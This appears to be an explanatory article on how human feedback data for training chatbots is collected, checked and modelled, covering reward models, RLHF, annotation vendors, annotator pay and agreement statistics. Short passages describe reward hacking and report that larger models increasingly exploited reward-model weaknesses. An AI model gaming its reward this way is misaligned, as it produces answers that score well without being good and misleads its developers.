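# Human feedback data for AI training: how labels, moderation decisions and preference comparisons are governed, and how reliable they are

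## What human feedback data is and how training uses it

Human feedback data consists of recorded human judgments about content or model outputs that AI developers use to train models. A company that builds a chatbot first trains a language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. It then trains the model further, a stage called fine-tuning, so that it answers questions usefully and declines certain requests. For much of this stage, nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers collect people's judgments and train the model towards what those people approved of. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert calls this data a proxy for preferences that no one can specify exactly. Collecting judgments is also practical because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

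### The kinds of record

A rating is a score for one item on its own, such as 4 out of 5 for an answer. The person who gives it, paid or volunteer, is called an annotator. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply collect the crudest kind of rating.

A moderation decision is a judgment about whether a piece of content breaks a written rule. For example, a moderator at a video site might compare a comment with the site's policy on threats and mark it as a violation.

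A preference comparison records that an annotator judged one answer to a prompt better than another.

Ratings, moderation decisions and preference comparisons need different kinds of checking. A rating of 4 depends on what the annotator thinks a 4 means. A reviewer can check a moderation decision against the rule and find it mistaken. A preference comparison shows only which answer the annotator preferred, so both answers may be right or both wrong. Lambert notes that a model can still learn from the better of two wrong answers. Developers mostly train on comparisons and use ratings as supplementary information. They can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the top-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

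Annotators also write demonstrations and rubrics, which are easy to confuse with these records but are not verdicts on existing answers. A demonstration is an answer that the model learns to imitate. A rubric is a list of criteria for one task that a person or another model later uses to grade answers. A bad line in a rubric affects every answer graded with it, whereas a bad demonstration supplies only one bad example.

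### One record, field by field

The comparison below is invented, but its fields are typical of what a careful developer would keep.

| Field | Content | Use in standard reward-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty. | Yes |
| Answer A | Rain washes tiny bits of salt out of rocks, and rivers carry them to the sea. When the sun dries up seawater, the salt stays behind. | Yes |
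| Answer B | Marine salinity derives chiefly from ions that continental weathering and hydrothermal vents supply. | Yes |
| Choice | A | Yes |
| Strength | 2 (A somewhat better) | Usually dropped |
| Annotator | a-20417 | No |
| Guidelines | Version 3.2 | No |
| Time | 14 May 2026, 10:42 UTC | No |

Both answers are true. The annotator preferred A because it suits a child, and presumably because the guidelines, the written instructions for judging answers, give weight to the intended reader. The strength field here uses a five-point scale on which 1 means "A much better", 3 is a tie and 5 means "B much better". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used an eight-point scale in its early work, which has no midpoint, so annotators had to lean one way. Lambert remarks in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook that the number of points and the option of a tie both change the resulting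 data.

Most of that detail disappears before training, because developers usually reduce the strength score to "chosen" and "rejected" labels. Meta tried to preserve it in Llama 2 by requiring a wider gap in score when one answer was strongly preferred, then dropped this requirement in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. The standard calculation doesn't use the last three fields, though an auditor would want those first.

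### From comparisons to a score

The usual way to turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden score, r, and assumes that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a judge prefers one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r(A)-r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

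A reward model learns from preference comparisons to give any answer such a score. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* that developers commonly build one from a language model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and its answer. They then fit it by minimising a loss, a measure of error. For each record, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice.

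Suppose the annotator chose answer A, but the untrained reward model scores A at 0.2 and answer B at 1.2. The formula gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise A's score and lower B's. Once A scores 1 point higher than B, the probability is 0.73, the loss is 0.31, and the record has much less effect on further adjustments. Over many thousands of records, the reward model learns which features are associated with being chosen, such as plain words in answers meant for children, and it can then score answers that no annotator has seen. Developers typically go through the comparisons only once, because repeated passes would fit the model to quirks of those records.

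The fitted score measures how consistently people choose an answer, not how good the answer is. If three quarters of annotators prefer A in some pair, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, whether or not the majority is right. The same r also has to represent everybody. Lambert lists the conditions under which a single score can faithfully represent preferences and concludes that almost none of them hold here, because people's preferences drift, depend on framing, and are sometimes circular, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The formula remains in use because it works tolerably well in practice.

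### From the score to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the reward model to train the chatbot itself. The chatbot generates answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity it maximises is

average r(answer) − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it started with, and β sets the price of moving. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is only an approximation. Push hard enough against it and the chatbot will produce answers that score well without being good, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.

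Comparisons are most useful when the answers come from a recent version of the model in training, or at least from a closely related model, because each model's answers have their own patterns. Developers therefore collect comparisons in rounds; Lambert cites 14 stages of collection for Llama 2. Older comparisons lose value as the model changes, and a large dataset may span several versions of the guidelines.

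Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation in 2023. *From Bradley-Terry to InfoNCE* explains that the method keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the learned score with a multiple of the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the probability the chatbot gives an answer divided by the probability its starting version gave the same answer. Fitting the formula to the comparisons then adjusts the chatbot directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement-learning stage.

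Developers can train a model on single thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes by using algorithms that don't need paired comparisons, such as Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. They commonly use moderation decisions to train a classifier, a model that estimates the probability that content breaks a rule. They can then use that estimate to filter training text or to penalise a chatbot's answers.

### Who supplies the labels

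Large developers buy many of their labels from data vendors, companies that recruit annotators and sell their judgments. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing among the vendors that recruit skilled professionals. Some developers employ their own annotators, which gives them closer control over how annotators are trained and supervised but requires a large staff. Contracts and quality checks differ widely between these arrangements.

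Platform moderators make their decisions to run a website, and any use in training comes afterwards. Many users also make choices for reasons other than training. ChatGPT has shown people two answers side by side and invited them to pick one, and the image generator Midjourney records which of several pictures a user selects. On Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, visitors vote between two answers or declare a tie.

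When a visitor to Arena picks the better of two answers, that vote may help shape models from a company that had no part in the conversation. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from the chipmaker Nvidia, which also releases open models, describes a reward model trained on three sources: HelpSteer3, a collection of preferences from human annotators; a commercially usable part of a public set of Arena votes; and artificially generated safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes RLHF training for another model with the same mixture.

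The remaining source is AI feedback, in which a model produces the labels or preferences instead of a person. A developer gives a model the prompt, the two answers and instructions, then stores the model's choice in the same format as an annotator's. AI feedback is cheap and fast, but not necessarily reliable. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, and few outsiders can find out.

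### Where human labels stand in 2026

Preference comparisons were once central to the process, and *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how that changed. In 2022 and 2023 the standard recipe, set by OpenAI's InstructGPT, went from demonstrations to a reward model to reinforcement learning. By 2024 open recipes had added rewards that a program can check. In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek centred the training of its R1 model on large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and in 2026 developers began training many specialist models and merging them into one.

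A checkable reward comes from an ordinary program that tests whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code runs correctly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends such rewards wherever the task permits, because the program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and has fewer flaws to exploit than a learned reward model. No program can determine which explanation of why the sea is salty is kinder to a child, and the guide acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way.

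Developers disagree about how much human labelling that remainder requires. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek no longer uses conventional reward models. For tasks that are hard to check, the model being trained also judges answers against rubrics, which DeepSeek says requires only a minimal set of human annotations. Nvidia still uses RLHF for conversation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model. In response, Nvidia used a larger generative reward model, which reasons in words about two answers before scoring and ranking them. Nvidia also added RLHF data while training for instruction-following and factual accuracy, to keep the model from overfitting to its training tasks.

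Anthropic also still uses human comparisons. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that workers from data platforms help improve its models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the training text. Neither document gives a quantity. Human labels probably make up a smaller share of the training signal than in 2022, but one label can now have a wider effect, because a generative reward model trained on it may grade millions of answers.

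### From choosing answers to writing criteria

Paid work has changed along with the training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the method behind much of the new demand. A rubric splits the quality of an answer into explicit criteria, a model judges each one, and the system combines the results into a single reward. A rubric for the salty-sea question might require that the answer mention rivers, explain why the salt stays behind, and avoid any word a ten-year-old would not know. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) covers work in which rubrics and checkable rewards together did better than either alone, so rubrics are also useful when answers can be checked.

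Writing a list of criteria for medicine, law or finance requires knowledge of the field. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), reports that AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write such criteria. One annotator, under the pseudonym Katya, joined a Mercor project whose managers referred to the buyer only as "the client". The several hundred people on the project spent hours on each task, which involved inventing a plausible user request, writing an ideal answer and listing in detail what made it ideal.

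Mercor was paying around 30,000 people by the hour in early 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Recruiters have advertised up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics, according to Bloomberg figures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). These advertised rates are for scarce skills, so they are a poor guide to ordinary pay. The PYMNTS article puts experts at only 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform. Some lawyers and doctors still do the older job of grading models' answers, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

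### Four questions of governance

Anyone responsible for a collection of these records has to answer four questions, and answering one well does not help much with the others.

Judging the quality of a label, such as the one in the salty-sea record, means asking whether other annotators would also choose A, whether annotator a-20417 would choose A again next month, and whether A is the better answer.

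The record lists the annotator, a-20417, and a version of the guidelines, but the annotator may have pasted both answers into a chatbot and copied its verdict.

The annotator's contract, the terms of the site where a user typed the prompt, and the licence on a public dataset can each forbid a use of human feedback data that the others allow.

Someone who can read the records may learn private information about users and annotators. If they can also edit the records, they can change the choice field from A to B, which makes the training algorithm raise r(B), and the altered record will look as orderly as before.

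Katya's next assignment at Mercor raised all four. Her task was to grade a chatbot's conversations with real users, many of whom appeared to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. A buyer might receive accurate grades from that project without knowing whether the users had agreed to let a stranger read their conversations. Outsiders know even less. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it.

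## How labels are commissioned and checked

A developer without annotators of its own first looks for a vendor. Lambert likens this to buying scarce computer chips, because vendors have a limited number of good annotators and can choose whom to serve. They favour customers with large budgets or famous names, and often discount the first batches to win the business. Buyers have to book weeks ahead for mathematics and programming. Lambert also describes repeated cases where vendors delivered the contracted data only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

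Microsoft's *What is "human data" and why is it important to source responsibly?* recommends checking a supplier's qualifications and writing expectations into the statement of work, the part of the contract that describes the job. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that using different vendors could lead to "markedly different" model performance, but it gives no figures and is referring to demonstrations, not comparisons.

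The choice of vendor may have affected the labels in HelpSteer3, for which Nvidia hired two companies. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) observed in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that annotators managed by Scale AI most often called one answer "better", while those managed by Translated leaned towards "slightly better". The researchers suspect that Scale AI had trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to express stronger preferences. But Translated's annotators were working on multilingual prompts from an older collection. Those prompts may have been easier, which would have made the two answers closer in quality.

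### Writing the guidelines

After signing a contract, the buyer and vendor agree on the annotation guidelines. Much of the text deals with awkward cases. Suppose a user asks how many times Spain has won football's European Championship, and the model answers three. That was correct until July 2024, when Spain won a fourth time. The HelpSteer3 guidelines required annotators to always mark such an answer as outdated, and to lower its correctness score unless it stated the date up to which it was accurate. Without such a rule, two conscientious annotators could easily score the answer differently.

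Guidelines also determine what the data leaves out. HelpSteer3's annotators had to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, along with requests for unsafe content, even if the user presented the request as fiction. A reward model trained only on this data has to extrapolate to those subjects from others.

The best-known public example of labeling guidelines comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The guidelines for the final evaluation defined helpful, truthful and harmless answers and explained how to weigh these qualities against each other. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness. However, annotators could rank the more helpful answer higher if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about something high-stakes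 such as medical advice. For borderline cases, OpenAI told annotators to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

While collecting the training data, OpenAI had instead told annotators to treat helpfulness as the most important quality. An annotator who followed the instructions could therefore choose a helpful answer containing a false claim when labeling training data and reject the same answer during evaluation. OpenAI also amended passages that annotators found confusing and changed the information they had to record about each prompt. Anyone who later pools such labels without the guideline version will see contradictions that come from the changed instructions, not from annotators' mistakes.

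### Selecting and training annotators

For InstructGPT, OpenAI recruited contractors through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive content and ranked model answers, and OpenAI compared their work with its researchers' own labels. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI set soft cutoffs of about 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but made the final choice by judgment.

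Meta set four tests for Llama 2:

- a 50-minute examination in grammar, reading comprehension and writing, with a pass mark of 90% on the first part;
- 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and answer writing, with 80% agreement required;
- 31 questions on grading and ranking answers, of which a candidate had to match the team's preferences on more than 26;
- written answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts, with an average mark above 4.

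It is unclear who had to take Meta's tests. Meta wrote that they selected people for its "different data collection tasks", but the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) interprets them as tests for people writing demonstrations and concludes that people comparing answers may not have had to take them.

Nvidia relied more on credentials for the specialist parts of HelpSteer3, requiring a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for other languages. Annotators for the original HelpSteer dataset had to complete a training course and pass preliminary assignments before joining.

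A qualification test catches people who cannot follow the guidelines or who judge very differently from the developer. It reveals little about how someone will work in the fifth hour of a shift. It also carries over the researchers' errors. If the researchers overrate confident answers, candidates who do the same are more likely to pass.

### Six weeks of deliveries

Lambert describes a small contract, worth around $500,000, in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer uses the first weeks for calibration, inspecting the labels, finding where annotators have read the guidelines differently, and asking for changes. Buyers often discard a larger share of these early batches because of quality problems.

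By the fourth or fifth week, the buyer hopes to see the new data improving its model. Its training software and evaluations must be ready before the first delivery for that to happen. A team that takes three weeks to process the first batch will send its corrections to the vendor when the contract is half over. It may also have to keep buying comparisons between answers from a model it no longer trusts, because the vendor has already reserved the annotators. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

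Meta collected its Llama 2 comparisons weekly too, and held back 1,000 from each batch to test its reward models. It excluded from the safety data every comparison in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one. Experienced content managers reviewed each demonstration and approved it, corrected small faults, or rejected it with written feedback. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar process for Llama 3, with additional quality analysis used to give annotators regular feedback. Some of the comparisons also include a third answer, an edited version that ranks above the chosen one.

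Training a model on a batch of labels is the most direct test of whether the batch is useful, but the developer cannot use the result to identify a careless annotator. Everyone's labels are mixed together, often with data from other sources, and the developer sees only the combined effect, so it needs other checks to judge individuals.

### Checking individual annotators

A gold item is a task with a trusted answer that the vendor hides among the ordinary ones. Suppose the vendor plants ten and requires at least nine correct answers. Someone guessing between two labels has about a 1% chance of passing, but an annotator who is right 90% of the time will still fail about one attempt in four. A vendor that dismisses people based on ten items will therefore lose many good annotators.

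Gold items work best in moderation, where a written rule can settle the answer. For preference comparisons, the vendor has to use pairs with an obvious winner, which can catch inattentive annotators but reveal little about how they judge closely matched pairs. Annotators may also learn to recognise the planted items, and if a gold answer is wrong, those who answer correctly are penalised.

An expert can instead inspect a sample of each annotator's ordinary work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how large that sample must be, using a model in which an annotator considers some comparisons carefully and chooses at random on the rest. For three of the four public datasets they examined, the expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator to separate careful people from somewhat careless ones. That estimate is optimistic because it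 assumes the expert knows how the whole population would vote on each pair. The fourth dataset needed far fewer checks because most of its pairs had a clear winner. The researchers point out that a company able to pay for this much expert time could simply hire the experts to annotate.

An invented example using their formula shows why the numbers are so large. Suppose three quarters of people prefer the same answer in every pair. An expert and a fully careful annotator, each judging by their own taste, will agree only 62.5% of the time. If the annotator flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs, agreement drops to 60%. An expert who checks 50 comparisons is very unlikely to notice the drop.

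Liu and colleagues propose showing each annotator some pairs twice. If a fully careful annotator would repeat the earlier choice 95% of the time, the same amount of coin-flipping lowers that figure to 86%. This gap is much easier to detect, and the method doesn't penalize annotators for unusual taste. But it misses consistent mistakes, so an annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading either will get a perfect score.

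Written reasons help reviewers check preference labels. Nvidia asked annotators to explain each choice in its comparisons, and HelpSteer3 required explanations of 10 to 50 words. A reviewer can reject a reason that praises an example the answer doesn't contain, or notice that the reason supports A while the recorded choice is B. The check is less effective when an annotator chooses carelessly and then writes a plausible reason.

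The reasons have so far been more useful for checking than for training. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model to write a reason before choosing an answer. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A model of the same design trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0, and their best models trained on numerical scores scored above 93.

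### Combining several judgments

Nvidia's main safeguard has been to have several people judge the same item. *HelpSteer* (2023) reports that annotators received guidelines with examples and that each annotation went through at least two human reviews. Nvidia's later datasets kept human review and added more judgments per item.

| Dataset | Annotators | Judgments per item | Released data |
|---|---|---|---|
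| HelpSteer | About 200, all in the US | 1 | 37,120 rated answers |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000, all in the US | At least 3 | 21,362 rated answers |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400, in 77 countries and regions | 3 to 5 | 40,476 comparisons |

For HelpSteer2, three annotators rated each answer for helpfulness and four other qualities on a five-point scale. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the answer. Wang, Dong and colleagues report in *HelpSteer2* (2024) that the vendor removed annotators whom it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others. Together, Nvidia and the vendor excluded about half of the annotations collected.

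The comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference went through a similar filter. Annotators used a scale from −3, meaning the first answer was much better, to 3, meaning the second was. They could not declare a tie, though they could reject both answers as invalid. Nvidia kept the three scores closest to each other and dropped the comparison if they spanned more than two points. For example, if four annotators gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, Nvidia would keep −1, 2 and 3, then drop the comparison because those scores span four points. This rule removed about 10% of tasks. Another 22% of the samples had an average that rounded to zero, and Nvidia left those out of training.

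Filtering raised chance-corrected agreement from 0.489 to 0.878. Much of that rise was inevitable, because removing dissenting judgments leaves those that agree. Filtering probably removes many careless labels, but it also removes difficult comparisons, including some where a minority had noticed an error that everyone else missed.

Expert adjudication is the usual way to keep difficult items rather than discard them. A senior annotator reads the disputed item, and sometimes the annotators' written reasons, and decides the label. This works well when a fact or a written rule can settle the dispute. If the dispute is about taste, the expert only adds another opinion. An adjudicator who sees only disputed items will also miss any error that all the annotators made.

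### Weighting annotators by their accuracy

When several annotators label the same items, a project can also estimate who is reliable and give their labels more weight. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. They addressed the problem that measuring annotators' accuracy requires the true labels, but finding those labels requires knowing which annotators to trust.

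The Dawid-Skene method starts with a guess at each item's true label, usually the majority vote. It then estimates each annotator's accuracy by comparing their labels with the guesses. It uses these estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label, giving more weight to annotators who appear more accurate. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose three annotators compare answers A and B. One is 90% accurate and picks A. The other two are each 60% accurate and pick B. A majority vote gives B. The weighting step asks how likely these three choices would be under each possibility:

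- If A is the true label, the first annotator is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
- If B is the true label, the first annotator is wrong and the other two are right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

The first number is four times the second, so if A and B were equally likely beforehand and the annotators made their errors independently, the probability of A is 80%. It would take six annotators with 60% accuracy, all choosing B, to outweigh the one with 90%.

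The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true label. This matters in moderation, where one person may miss many real threats but almost never flag a harmless comment. A flag from that person is therefore much stronger evidence than a pass.

The assumption most likely to fail is that annotators make errors independently. If the two weaker annotators copied their choice from the same chatbot, their votes should count as one judgment, and the odds for A should be 6 to 1. Shared errors do more damage when they are common. If most annotators believe confident false statements, the majority vote will be wrong on many items, and the method will then rate the one person who looked up the facts as less reliable.

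Preference comparisons add another difficulty because they may have no true label. Liu and colleagues stress that two careful people can legitimately prefer different answers. The method treats people with minority tastes as inaccurate and reduces their influence.

Estimating each annotator's accuracy also requires many labels from each person. HelpSteer3's released comparisons average only about 19 to 32 judgments per annotator, not counting those Nvidia discarded. Accuracy estimates based on so few judgments could easily be off by ten percentage points. Having fewer annotators each do more work would make them easier to assess, but the data would represent fewer people's preferences.

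### Unclear guidelines, pay and deadlines

Clearer instructions probably improved agreement between annotators in HelpSteer2, but the data doesn't show by how much. Annotators rated answers for coherence, and at first it was unclear whether that included consistency with earlier parts of the conversation. Nvidia clarified this and other points with the vendor. Chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.169 to 0.387 on coherence and from 0.465 to 0.706 on helpfulness, but these increases also include the effect of keeping only the three closest ratings and removing unreliable annotators.

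Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to compare a bonus for annotators who pass a quality threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Under both schemes, the company does worse than it would if it could observe effort directly, but checking more items narrows the gap. With four times as many checks, the gap falls to about a quarter of its size under steadily rising pay, but only to about half under the threshold bonus. These results assume that annotators weigh earnings against effort in a particular way, and the researchers did not test them on people at work.

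Evidence about deadlines and sudden changes comes mainly from annotators' own accounts. *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (Dzieza, 2026) drew on interviews with more than 30 workers. It described workers who waited for tasks in the evening and asked how long the work would last, so they would know whether they could sleep. When no answer came, they exchanged tips for staying awake. The 凤凰网 article about Katya, the Mercor annotator, is a Chinese version of the same report.

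Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she joined and cancelled it a few days later. On her second, managers announced new tasks at half an hour's notice, and everyone in the project's chat channel dropped what they were doing to complete them before they ran out. On a later project, she had to finish harder tasks in the same time for $8 an hour less. Nearly every worker interviewed said that projects became more demanding as they went on, while the time allowed and the pay fell. Managers replaced people who couldn't keep up, so the projects presumably lost some of the experience those workers had gained during calibration.

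The high advertised rates for specialists give little protection against irregular work. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). But when OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT annotators, the 19 who replied generally enjoyed the work and thought the pay fair, although some found it repetitive. That project was smaller, and OpenAI was surveying its own annotators.

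None of these workers' accounts includes data on label accuracy. Tired people racing a progress bar plausibly make more mistakes, but showing this would require an experiment. A vendor could randomly assign annotators different time limits for the same items and compare their labels with trusted answers.

The interviews describe one way pressure undermines the checks. Mercor's annotators work under software called Insightful, which records their activity to the second, prompts them if they stop typing for several minutes, and can lead to deductions for time it classes as unproductive. The companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and to prevent cheating, including the use of AI. Although it can detect someone billing for hours away from the desk, it cannot distinguish careful reading from idleness.

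One retail specialist's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the time-tracking software and used chatbots to help write the tasks. Chris, a television writer, switched it off while he read the instructions. He also switched it off whenever he exceeded the limit, and kept working unpaid. His recorded times were therefore shorter than the work actually took, which would have misled anyone who used them to set the next deadline.

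## Do annotators agree with each other and with themselves?

Most checks on annotators compare one person's labels with another's, so they work only if careful people tend to agree. Annotators agree only moderately on preference comparisons. Two people who see the same pair of answers pick the same one roughly 60% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. The limited evidence on people who judge the same pair twice suggests that they agree with themselves about as often.

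### Four statistics

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is misleadingly high when one label is rare. Suppose two moderators each check the same 100 comments and each flag 10, with 4 in common. Each flagged 6 comments that the other passed, so they agree on the other 88, of which both flagged 4 and both passed 84. But two people who each flagged 10 comments at random would agree on about 82, with about 1 flagged by both and 81 passed by both.

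Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two people achieved:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low value here reflects real disagreement, since when one moderator flagged a comment, the other flagged it only four times in ten.

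Kappa can also make labels look much less reliable than they are. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use remembered preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5%. Their kappa was 0, because an annotator who accepted every pair without reading it would also have reached 99.5% agreement. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the frequency of each label.

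On graded scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With the usual quadratic weights, a gap of two steps counts four times as much as a gap of one.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the items. It works with any number of annotators, with missing labels and with graded scales. For the two moderators, alpha is 0.34, almost the same as kappa.

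The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the items, as opposed to annotators' habits and random noise. Averaging several people's scores removes some of the noise, so the ICC of an average over k annotators is higher than that of one:

ICC of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

### Published figures

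OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported some of the earliest detailed figures. Annotators chose the better of two summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another at a similar rate, 73%, on the subset where they had labelled most. Their agreement ranged from about 65% on two summaries from the same model to about 80% when one was the human-written reference and about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. OpenAI later screened candidate annotators for InstructGPT using a soft cutoff of about 75% agreement with researchers, roughly the rate at which researchers in the 2020 study had agreed with one another.

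Agreement was lower in the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Anthropic released in 2022. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. Wu also asked 50 online participants to judge pairs from that dataset, and they matched the recorded choice only 56% of the time.

In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind two later datasets, Nvidia's HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, which has about 10,000 comparisons. The table also includes two studies described below, one of rating formats and one of speech.

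| Data | Judgment | Whose agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Better of two summaries | Annotators with each other | 72% raw |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Better of two summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% raw |
| Anthropic comparisons, 2022 | Better of two answers | Annotators with researchers | 63% raw |
| MultiPref | Better of two answers, and by how much | Two crowd workers and two experts per pair | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
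| HelpSteer2 | Difference between two helpfulness ratings | Three to five paid annotators per pair | Weighted kappa 0.39 |
| Anthropic comparisons, relabelled in 2025 | Better of two answers, ties allowed | 33 graduate students, two per pair | 59% raw, kappa 0.40 |
| Anthropic comparisons, relabelled in 2026 | Better of two answers | 50 online participants with the original label | 56% raw |
| PRISM replies, 2026 | Score from 1 to 100 | About nine US participants per reply | ICC for one annotator: 0.24 reading, 0.31 listening |

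These numbers can't be used to rank the datasets by quality, because the pairs differ in difficulty, some studies allowed ties, and a kappa of 0.40 doesn't mean 40% agreement. The HelpSteer2 figure is well below the 0.706 that Nvidia published for helpfulness, because Zhang and colleagues kept the judgments that Nvidia had filtered out and compared differences between two ratings, which contain the noise of both ratings.

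Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs where no annotator felt strongly. They examined samples of these disputes and found that the most common cause was the length and detail of the answers. Factual errors and other outright faults contributed to 14% of the disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

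Summary results can hide low agreement on individual pairs. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the majority choices of MultiPref's crowd workers with those of its experts. The two groups favoured opposite answers on 29.8% of items, yet ranked the six models in the same order, because disagreements in both directions cancelled out over thousands of comparisons. This is acceptable for a company that only wants to know which model people like better, but a reward model learns from the individual records, where the disagreements remain.

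Few public datasets let researchers measure annotator agreement. In PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 models, each participant scored only their own conversations, so no two people judged the same item. HelpSteer2 contained only averaged scores until Zhang and colleagues released the individual judgments.

### How many annotators are enough?

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, filled part of that gap by having new people score 100 exchanges from PRISM. They recruited 106 people in the United States. Half read the replies and half heard them in a synthetic voice. Everyone used a slider from 1 to 100 that didn't show the number. After the researchers excluded people who had preferred a nonsensical answer in an attention check, each reply had about nine scores.

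A single annotator's scores were a poor guide to other annotators' scores, with an ICC of 0.24 for text and 0.31 for speech. Averaging the scores of about nine people raised the ICC to 0.74 for text and 0.81 for speech. By the formula above, reaching 0.80 for text would take about 13 annotators, and three would reach only 0.49. OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison in its summarisation work, and Nvidia collected three to five.

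Even a stable average may hold only for the format in which people judged the material. The readers' and the listeners' averages favoured the same reply on just 53 of the 100 prompts. Many of the pairs of replies were close, and the two groups agreed more often when the gap was large. Still, text comparisons used to train a voice assistant may reflect judgments that listeners don't share.

A low agreement score can result from how labels are recorded, even when annotators prefer the same reply. In the study, alpha was close to zero for the choice between first reply, second reply and tie. This was largely because the researchers had varied the order of the replies, so two people who preferred the same reply could end up with opposite labels.

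### Ratings against comparisons

Developers favour comparisons partly because they expect people to agree on them more than on ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this by having 33 graduate students rate answers from Anthropic's data one at a time and, on another occasion, choose between the same answers in pairs.

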